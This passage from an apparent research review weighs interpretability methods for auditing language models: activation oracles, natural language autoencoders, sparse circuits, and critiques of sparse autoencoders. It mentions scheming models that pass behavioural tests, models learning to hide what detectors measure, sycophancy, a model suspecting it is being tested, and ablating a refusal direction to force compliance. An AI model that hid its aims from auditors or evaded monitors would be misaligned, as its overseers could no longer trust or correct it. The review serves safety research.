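Karvonen and colleagues left out the sparse list and broadened the training. Their "activation oracles" learn from about a million examples, which include questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after an activation. They tested the oracles on four auditing tasks against the best published results. In one task, models had been taught to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. It matched or beat every earlier internals-based method on all four tasks, and the black-box methods on three.

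Training an oracle took 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. At an assumed 4 dollars an hour, the larger one costs 360 dollars, so at the 200 dollars saved per task in the earlier example, it would pay for itself on the second task. This ignores the researchers' time, which surely cost more. With $C$ this small, a tool for many tasks is easy to afford, and its value depends on whether its answers are good enough and how much they cost to check.

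Later evidence on that point is discouraging. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on models that had not been trained to keep a secret. About half the answers in one sample were too vague to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. For example, while the model worked on a puzzle about melting ice cubes, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

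They also suspected that many correct answers came from what they call text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby words from the activation and answers from those. Anyone who can read the text can do that without an oracle. To test this, they gave a model a complete puzzle or one with a crucial fact missing, then forced it to write the same neutral phrase in both cases, so the nearby words were identical. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing.

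The oracle also did worse than a specialised tool at detecting which answers the model had changed to please the user. Its best AUC was 0.60, while a linear probe reached 0.77. The probe's figure is probably too high because the researchers scored it on its own training data.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), mentored by Karvonen and Nanda, tried to fix these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They wrote new training questions about what a model will do later in its reasoning that are hard to answer from the text so far. They also gave the oracle activations from five layers at once. On their own suite of tasks, where a score of zero is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They attribute the poor sycophancy result largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No", which lowers its accuracy but not its AUC. In their own test, the original oracle had 50% accuracy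 and an AUC of 0.83. This tendency can't fully explain the earlier result, which was already measured by AUC.

Invented answers are still common, but a simple consistency check can filter out many of them. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked it ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but it answered only about a fifth of the questions. That may be a good trade for someone who needs a few reliable leads, but it is a poor one for someone who needs to check every case.

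Oracles did about as well against specialised tools as SAEs had. Extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to lift the oracle above simple linear probes. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complicated open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but concede that in many settings reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight. On one test of that kind, the original oracle beat Qwen3-8B, the model under study, when Qwen answered the same questions from the full text. So a general tool for reading activations adds something on some questions, but probably on fewer than the range of questions it can be asked would suggest.

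Other researchers are trying to share one reader among several models, which would spread the work of building it over more uses. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests such a reader on classification, retrieving facts and summarising. It mainly compares the reader with other activation readers, so its results help with choosing a reader but provide little evidence on whether to use one at all.

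### Descriptions without a question

An oracle learns from questions whose answers somebody knows, which limits what its makers can teach it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation $h$ in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description $z$ alone. Both aim to reduce

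$$\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. It is the SAE's reconstruction error again, with a paragraph of English in place of the sparse code. Nothing in this objective forces the English to mean what it seems to mean, so the researchers start both copies off on ordinary text summaries and penalise drifting too far from readable language. The descriptions eventually account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

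Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. When automated agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those with other tools, even without access to the model's training data. The tool's descriptions often get details wrong, such as naming a king the text never mentions, so users look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

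Using the tool to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested comes closest to the problem Marks described, because nobody can label an activation with what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked that the descriptions mention testing more often on evaluations than on real user traffic, and less often after an evaluation is rewritten to be more realistic. These checks are sensible, but a tool that only detected how artificial the text looked would also pass them. Ruling that out would take examples in which a text looks like a test but the model treats it as real, and nobody could collect those without already having another way of knowing what the model believes.

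## The view that the value is scientific understanding

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders describe what a model's activations seem to represent, but they don't explain how the model computed them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this by working out the algorithms a network runs, and many of its researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. In December 2025, four days after Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on this goal, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, wants to fully understand how neural networks work. He admits that this might be impossible, but he thinks the point of research is to make big bets and that few achievements would be as valuable as this one.

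### What understanding would add

Gao's main worry is that a model's behaviour may fit several explanations equally well. A scheming model, which hides its real aims until it can act on them, could pass the same tests as a harmless one. Similarly, Gemini obeyed the clarified prompt in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, but this didn't show whether it had any tendency to resist. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging a program with print statements. The programmer makes the program print a few values, runs it again, and learns a little each time. With a debugger, she can stop the program and look at everything inside it, and she often discovers that she had been making several wrong assumptions.

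Gao also expects AGI to be very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Someone who knows why a safety technique works can tell which changes would break it before it fails. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. A commenter on his post added that training a model against a detector's signal rewards the model for hiding whatever the detector measures, and that developers who understood the cause of the problem could correct the cause instead.

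Google DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models. If they don't, the team says, it is hard to know what research will transfer, and much existing mechanistic work doesn't transfer well anyway. This is a good argument against assuming that any explanation will stay useful as models change. An exact account of how one small model closes quotation marks might be useless for its successor. Gao's argument depends on principles that recur across models, and he says only that researchers might find them.

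### How to score an explanation

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind's team that a field needs good feedback to make progress. He thinks ambitious interpretability has such feedback, though the tests he accepts compare an explanation with the model rather than with a rival method.

One test concerns single units. Researchers write an explanation of when a neuron or latent is active, use it to simulate the activations, and put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. A simple way to score this is

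$$\frac{L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{real}}},$$

where each $L$ is the model's prediction error, and "frozen" means that the units stay at their average values whatever the input. Suppose the error is 2.0 with the real activations, 3.0 with frozen ones and 2.2 with simulated ones. The explanation then scores 0.8. If the simulated activations also give an error of 3.0, it scores 0, because the model would have done as well with no explanation at all.

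The other test concerns circuits, which are sets of units and connections that carry out some behaviour. Researchers remove everything outside the supposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives, then remove only the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. They usually remove a unit by fixing its activation at its average value. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this shouldn't affect the behaviour.

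Gao concedes that the strongest tests the field can devise "give a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and he wants them to move to stricter ones as methods improve. He points out that AI companies have made rapid progress without a watertight definition of AGI. But researchers can't compare methods using a test that gives them all zero, so in practice their feedback comes from the weaker tests. Gao also thinks the field should reward rigour more, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one.

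### Circuits in sparse models

His best evidence comes from models built to be easier to understand. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to many others, which makes any computation hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero.

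They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the place where the quotation has to close.

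A circuit for counting brackets gave them something better to test. In Python, a simple list ends with "]" and a list inside another list ends with "]]". The model has to choose, so it needs some measure of how many brackets are open. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head takes an average over all the tokens so far,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} o_t,$$

where $o_t$ is high at an opening bracket and low elsewhere. A later head checks whether the average is above a threshold, and if so the model writes "]]".

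Averaging is a poor way to count, and its errors are easy to predict. Let $o_t$ be 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and suppose the model writes "]]" when the average of $o_t$ is above 0.15 and "]" when it is below. In ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to wrongly write "]". If a stray opening bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the average above 0.15, we would expect the model to wrongly write "]]".

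The full model made both mistakes. The researchers confirmed that it failed on long lists, as the extracted circuit did, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Someone with no knowledge of the circuit might also have found the problem by trying long lists, though nobody measured how long that would have taken. But the circuit gave the researchers a specific reason to try them and let them predict which error to expect.

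The result rests on only three circuits, which the team chose because they looked simple and worked out by hand, spending about a day on each. Gao says that these circuits use only half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviour about as complex as that of a well-known circuit from 2022, which contained more than two dozen attention heads. He accepts that the comparison is awkward, since the 2022 researchers had to explain a model that already existed. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

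Computing power is a harder problem. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one by training a translation between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the wrong mark. A similar experiment on another task had a smaller effect. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that sparse models will become efficient enough for frontier use. Gao thinks a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

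### When a neat circuit is wrong

A replication raised doubts about the test for circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* studied models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But it also found circuits that looked sensible and performed well with the rest of the model removed, yet did not describe the model accurately.

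One task was to finish sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every sentence used to find the circuit had one male and one female name, so two rules would work equally well. The right rule is to match the gender of the first name, and the wrong one is to pick the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers when both names are male or both are female. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been using the right rule. The replicator ran the search for a circuit 100 times from different random starting points. Of the 77 runs that reached the target performance, many produced a circuit that followed the wrong rule.

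The search could even find a circuit for something the model had never learned. The replicator made up a task in which the next word after a sentence about a boy should be "is" and after one about a girl should be "when". A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy.

A commenter offered a likely explanation. Many units in a network have effects that cancel out, so a search that can remove any of them can produce almost any desired answer by choosing which ones to remove. The replicator had also set removed units to zero instead of to their average, because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. So the result doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits are wrong. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant units to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it still works after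 the most damaging removals.

Goodhart's law therefore applies to tests of understanding as well as to proxy tasks. Researchers who looked only for smaller circuits with good performance would get neater but less accurate explanations. In the replication, someone exposed the error by asking what the circuit implied about sentences that had not been used to find it. The bracket circuit had passed a similar check on long lists.

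Google DeepMind's team similarly recommends checking its own explanatory work by predicting what an intervention will do and then trying it. In the team's example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them. Researchers tried this, and the model complied.

### How much understanding is attainable

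The first commenter under Gao's post asks what "full understanding" would mean. Nobody could know everything about a model, because it absorbs more detail from the world than one person can hold in mind. Perhaps full understanding means being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might overturn it, which again requires knowing the whole model.

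A more modest aim is to get answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this but now thinks it is hard in practice too. One reason is self-repair. When researchers remove part of a network, later parts compensate, so the removed part can look unimportant when it isn't. The commenter also asks why anyone who settles for this aim should call the work ambitious and not pragmatic.

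This objection is strongest against the first use Gao mentions. Finding one mechanism for scheming may be enough to show that a model is scheming, but to show that it isn't, researchers would have to know they hadn't missed one. Google DeepMind's team thinks that networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, partial understanding could still explain a lot, as it did with the brackets, but it would leave many places where a mechanism for scheming could go unnoticed.

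The commenter likes most of the research Gao wants and thinks much of it is more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems. The commenter suspects the two of them would disagree little about what to do next, and mainly objects to justifying research by the value of a goal that probably can't be reached.

### Discoveries nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the planning that Google DeepMind's team asks for. In a comment on its post, he argued that focusing on impact, comparative advantage and work that is useful within ten years will steer researchers away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory. Ngo called this a provocative version of his claim. In a later reply,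 he said that mechanistic interpretability was one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, because he was unsure whether most other work in the area helped or did harm.

Newton and Darwin show that great discoveries can come without a plan, but they don't show how often unplanned research leads to one. Most people who follow their curiosity for years don't make a great discovery. Google DeepMind's team replies that persevering with a great idea is the easy part and "figuring out which ideas are the great ones" is hard. Another commenter told Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

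The team also suspects that interpretability already has too much curiosity-driven research, since many researchers enjoy that work most. It wants some of the field to continue with it, but would move the next researcher towards pragmatism. The team could be right about this even if Ngo is right about where breakthroughs come from, because the value of adding a researcher depends on how many people already do each kind of work. The team admits that it is hard to judge whether there is too much reverse-engineering in particular.

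Its compromise is to let researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they should look for a task or prediction that could validate what they have found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on, though they may extend the limit once. Ngo's worry applies to this too, because two weeks is a short time to find out whether a strange idea has merit.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with a looser rule. According to Google DeepMind, the team starts with an interesting question, tries whatever occurs to them and follows their curiosity until they understand what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. One project he supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays.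 The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before finding that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to track how strongly the model was in that character. That gave them their first question that a task could answer, which was whether holding the model at the assistant end of this direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

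Google DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had begun by looking for a task, but it doubts that most people should copy the method. Lindsey's team is small, has unusually good judgement about what to pursue, and is among the first to study each new Anthropic model's internals, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. A student with an old open model has none of these advantages. Google DeepMind's team also chose these examples because they succeeded, so they don't show how many months of similar exploration produced nothing.

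### Better models as evidence

Potts lists cases where he thinks interpretability has improved AI systems, in reply to critics who say it hasn't. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found an image classifier better than any before it by using a new method of tracing a network's decisions. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models (a family of alternatives to the transformer), and research on "register tokens" improved transformers that process images. He adds that all major innovations come from extensive study of how networks learn and behave.

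Like the examples from Orgad and colleagues, these support a claim about the long run. They don't show how much later designers needed the earlier findings, or whether trial and error would have led them to the same designs. Potts's broader statement is weaker support, because he counts informal analysis and experimenting by intuition as interpretability. On that definition, almost any improvement that somebody thought about first is a success for the field, so the statement is little help in deciding whether to fund SAEs or the search for circuits.

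Potts himself says that the record on safety is much worse. In spring 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour, found the cause by ordinary analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without using circuit analysis. He still can't cite a safety success for interpretability. If he were responsible for a model's risks today, he would rely on massive behavioural testing and invest in interpretability for when that testing starts to fail.

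Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off", and Goodfire thinks good tools might have let them trace that impression to a cause in time. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that any tool available then could have done it.

Goodfire also values understanding for what it could teach people about the world. Some scientific models have learned from more data than any person could read, and may contain ideas that are new to their fields. The company reports that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Biologists already knew the tree, so this tested the method and was not a discovery about evolution. But it shows that researchers who study scientific models can compare their findings with measurements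 of the physical world. They rarely have such an independent check when they study a language model's beliefs or intentions.

### Two scoreboards

By 2026 some people thought the demand for results on tasks was distorting the field. The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, describes two scoreboards. One measures whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and the other measures whether a method improved a chosen number, such as the rate at which a monitor catches deception. A method can do well on either without doing well on the other. Yogesh complains that when researchers try to keep both scores, "the metric one eats the other", because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress.

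This problem is worse because work on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting but has to compete with it on the same tasks. If only the projects that win can continue, the field will drop work that produced understanding but did not beat the baseline. Ngo tells a similar story about AI as a whole, in which early researchers were trying to understand thought and the field later put this aside to pursue more legible measures. He also warns that it is easy to make such a story fit in hindsight.

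Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6. The tool's makers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the tool could describe thoughts that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that it fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool. These limitations are real, but the example doesn't show that explanatory work is being crowded out. To show that, one would need to know what Anthropic's researchers would have studied instead, or find a good line of explanatory work that somebody abandoned because it lost to a baseline.

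Google DeepMind's team exempts explanations from baselines, which offers some protection, but only to the minority of safety work that the team doesn't count as methods. Explanatory work has also continued. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* was a poster at ICML 2026, and its follow-up on single weights appeared that July. Yogesh thinks tasks are driving out understanding, while Google DeepMind's team thinks most of the field still prefers curiosity-driven science, but neither has done a count to check.

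## The view that untested claims of value protect failed methods

When sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes, their defenders answered that the method was valuable for discovery, for problems without labels, or for scientific understanding. Any of these answers may be right, but critics worry that defenders have so many available. If researchers can respond to each loss by naming a benefit that nobody has measured, no result can count against the method, and it may keep its funding whether or not it works.

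Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, presented much of this argument before the defeats of 2025. In his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of twelve posts from 2023, he argued that interpretability tools should have to compete with every other tool an engineer might use. He complained that most papers used their own evaluations, which let researchers pick measures that made their methods look good.

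Casper added a thirteenth post, *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In it, he compared the paper with ten predictions he had made about it on 5 May. He had given a 99% chance that the researchers would look at what activated a latent and judge whether it seemed coherent, a 95% chance that they would turn hand-picked latents up or down, and an 80% chance that they would give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task. He gave the other seven results chances of 5% to 25%. These included removing a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with screening the training data, and fixing a bug that did not appear in the SAE's training data.

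By his count, the paper did the first three things and none of the others. His scoring rule comes to

$$\sum_i (o_i - p_i) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the paper did the thing and 0 if it didn't, and $p_i$ is the probability he had given it. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, but the score is weak evidence of that. If the ten outcomes were independent, the total would typically land within about one of 3.74, and "the first three and nothing else" was the likeliest single outcome on his own probabilities. The exercise is better evidence that he knew which demonstrations the field would produce and which it would leave out.

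The Manifold forecasting question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* asked whether researchers would publicly achieve eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Its creator presumed that they hadn't, invited anyone who disagreed to make the case, and then resolved the question to "no" in June 2025. That is some evidence of slow progress, though nobody seems to have checked the items one by one.

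Casper also accused the paper of "Motte and Bailey" claims, broad claims that a researcher can swap for narrower ones when somebody objects. One of his examples was "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This could mean that some of the features are interpretable, or that SAEs make large models interpretable in general. He connected such claims to a policy memo that said recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Commenters blamed the memo's source, the venture capital firm a16z, because Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done. Casper called this basically fair, but still expected that confident headline claims had contributed to the misunderstanding.

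### An argument from the field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, extend the complaint to more than a decade of research. Their article appeared in AI Frontiers two months after Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority. It reviews a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Others spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but their account worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

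Hendrycks and Hiscott think such failures should be expected. A model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, so it must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability to receive fewer resources and say safety strategy should assume it won't succeed.

This argument from track record partly conflicts with the charge that nothing can count against these methods. If the BERT neuron failed on new data, then that result did count against it. Researchers remained confident in the wider programme and moved on to another method. The charge therefore applies better to mechanistic interpretability as a whole than to any one technique.

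Hendrycks and Hiscott are also less demanding of their preferred alternative, representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They list things it has achieved, such as making models more honest, but don't say whether prompting or finetuning would have done as well. In AxBench, a simple method of the same general kind, called difference in means, steered models far worse than prompting did.

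*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, makes similar complaints. It finds that researchers often report carefully selected examples and omit adequate baselines, and that many methods have no clear intended use, which makes it hard to compare how useful they are. Without a stated use, it is also hard to show that a method has failed.

### Popper and Lakatos on rescuing a theory

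In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He thought Marx's theory of history had once met this condition, because it predicted what a coming revolution would be like. When events went differently, he said, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the events to make them agree, which saved the theory from refutation but made it untestable.

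Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory from refutation by adding an assumption, changing a definition or doubting the experimenter's competence. He called such moves "conventionalist stratagems", and he would allow a new assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. Forrester (2017), in *Popper vs Conventionalism*, quotes his rule for an improperly rescued theory: "we shall test it afresh, and reject it, as circumstances may require". So even for Popper, an ad hoc change obliges the theory's defenders to face another test but doesn't itself refute the theory.

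In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that spot. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals protected Newton's theory from an awkward observation, but both were respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets.

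Imre Lakatos, who taught alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, made such rescues central to his account of science. He thought we should judge research programmes, which may last for decades, rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members only adjust it to fit facts that others have already found.

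Mechanistic interpretability seems to have a hard core of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. They argue that the project is intractable without it. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that much the same idea is only an assumption. The failure of SAEs couldn't refute it, because another method might succeed. Lakatos would not object to that in itself, but he would ask whether each new method had led to successful predictions that nobody would otherwise have made.

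### A testable explanation and a testable claim of value

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, so an explanation nobody could refute wouldn't belong to the field. But every explanation in a field could be falsifiable and the field could still be a poor use of money.

Nanda gave a good example of a falsifiable explanation in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The ROME method edits a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gives directions to the tower by way of Rome, which suggests that the edit replaced one fact with another, but it might instead have added a new fact so strong that it drowns out the old one. One test is to tell the model "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then ask where Barack Obama was born. The model answers Rome, which is hard to explain if the edit only replaced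 a fact about the tower.

That test exposed a mistake about what the edit does. It didn't show whether research on editing facts is worth doing, which depends on what people can do with the edits and how well they could do the same things by finetuning or changing the prompt. Whether an edit removes knowledge or only suppresses it also matters in practice. Anyone who wants to publish a model with no knowledge of bioweapons needs that knowledge removed, and Nanda warns that existing methods mostly suppress it.

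Much of the recent writing on falsifiability is about explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) draws on a 2020 critique by Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that heatmaps and similar pictures often describe a model without making a falsifiable claim. The paper says that causal and mechanistic work does better, but that many current interpretations still fall short. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) describes a common fault it calls "validation metric substitution". Researchers back a causal claim with a good score on some measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but don't state the assumptions under which the score would support the claim.

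Fixing these faults would give the field better explanations, but it wouldn't answer Casper's question of whether those explanations help anyone find and fix problems. Showing that every hypothesis is testable wouldn't answer it either. Critics can make the opposite mistake if they see SAEs do worse than linear probes and conclude that SAE research makes no testable claims about models.

### The precedent of saliency maps

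Saliency maps had a similar history some years earlier. They are meant to show which parts of an input drove a model's decision. The simplest kind, for an image classifier, gives each pixel $i$ the value

$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

which is how strongly the score $f_c$ for the chosen class responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Displayed as an image, the values often light up the bird or the dog in the photograph, and people find this convincing.

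In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the model has learned. In one test, they replaced the model's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys the model's ability to classify, so a map that explained its decisions should change completely. In the other, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained model.

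Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which had produced some of the most attractive pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model's higher layers. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. People had presumably trusted them because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird". Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the test against saliency maps in general, which is too broad, since some kinds passed.

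Passing shows only that a saliency map depends on the model, not that it helps the person looking at it. One of the main hopes for these maps was that they would reveal when a model relied on a misleading cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an artefact, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to the training images of one class, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on it. They then tried saliency maps, concept-based explanations and explanations that identify influential training examples.

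The result depended on what the user already knew. A user who suspects the tag can give the model an image with a tag and see whether the map highlights it. Without that suspicion, the user has only ordinary images, and could detect the problem only if the model's explanations for those images looked different from a normal model's. The methods were ineffective in this second situation, especially for the blur, which has no particular location for a map to highlight. Saliency maps also gave false alarms by highlighting artefacts that the model didn't rely on.

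This precedent partly supports the critics. Researchers were publishing saliency maps for images by 2013, and years passed before anyone ran these checks. In the meantime, people treated the maps' visual appeal as evidence. But the 2022 study also shows that it is possible to test whether a method reveals things its users don't suspect. An experimenter can plant something without the user's knowledge and see whether the method reveals it. Defenders of SAEs therefore can't say that discovery is inherently too open-ended to measure.

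### What researchers promised for sparse autoencoders, and when

Whether this criticism applies to SAEs depends partly on when researchers began to value them for discovery. A researcher who already did so in 2024 can't have invented that value to explain away the 2025 results where SAEs lost to baselines.

The early papers made modest claims about practical uses. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reported that latents were easier to interpret than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods. They hoped this would help make models more transparent and easier to steer. In the same year, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that most mechanistic interpretability "isn't even aimed at being useful right now". If that was right, much of the field hadn't promised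 the practical results that SAEs later failed to deliver. But the field had attracted people and money partly in the name of safety, so Casper thought it was fair to ask for practical results.

Confidence about the science was higher. In May 2024, Chris Olah, a founder of the field, told the *New York Times* that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Later that year, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he recalled that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's main open problem, and he moved on to "the next five hurdles". His confidence now looks premature, because researchers have since found several problems with SAEs, including insensitive latents and multiple equally good ways of decomposing the same activations.

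| When | Claim or hope | What has happened to it since |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Latents are easier to interpret than neurons | Well supported, though mostly on the field's own measures |
| Autumn 2023 | SAEs will make models easier to steer | Lost to simple methods at first; better choice of latents has closed part of the gap |
| March 2024 | Circuits of latents can reveal mechanisms nobody anticipated | Some striking cases, but few comparisons with other ways of finding them |
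| March 2024 | A person can remove a misleading cue without labels for it | Worked on biographies, where deleting words worked about as well |
| May 2024 | SAEs still find interpretable latents in a large commercial model | Supported, with up to a third of the variance unexplained |
| Before 2025 | SAEs will give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts | Not achieved, and many former supporters have given it up |

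The third row matters most to the charge. Marks and colleagues presented *Sparse Feature Circuits* partly as a way to understand unanticipated mechanisms, about a year before the main defeats. Casper, a critic, wrote in May 2024 that SAEs might well help people find "useful clues and insights", and his public prediction about fixing a novel bug was a test of discovery. Some of the work on headlines that Peng and colleagues cite appeared in February 2025, before two of the three main comparisons. So the accusation that defenders made up the discovery claim afterwards is wrong.

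A milder version of the accusation is still fair. Supporters first hoped SAEs would be useful for several things, including discovery, and discovery became the main reason for using them only after the other uses had gone badly. For most of the time before that, supporters gave examples of discoveries without saying which other method would have missed them. The examples were real, but nobody had specified a result that would have shown SAEs to be bad at discovery.

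A method's defenders can seem to keep changing their excuse partly because they are different people with different views. McGrath values unsupervised discovery, Marks cares more about problems without labelled data, and Gao wants complete explanations. None of them is responsible for what another promised. A field can still protect a failed method in this way without anyone behaving badly, since somebody's favourite claim will usually still be untested.

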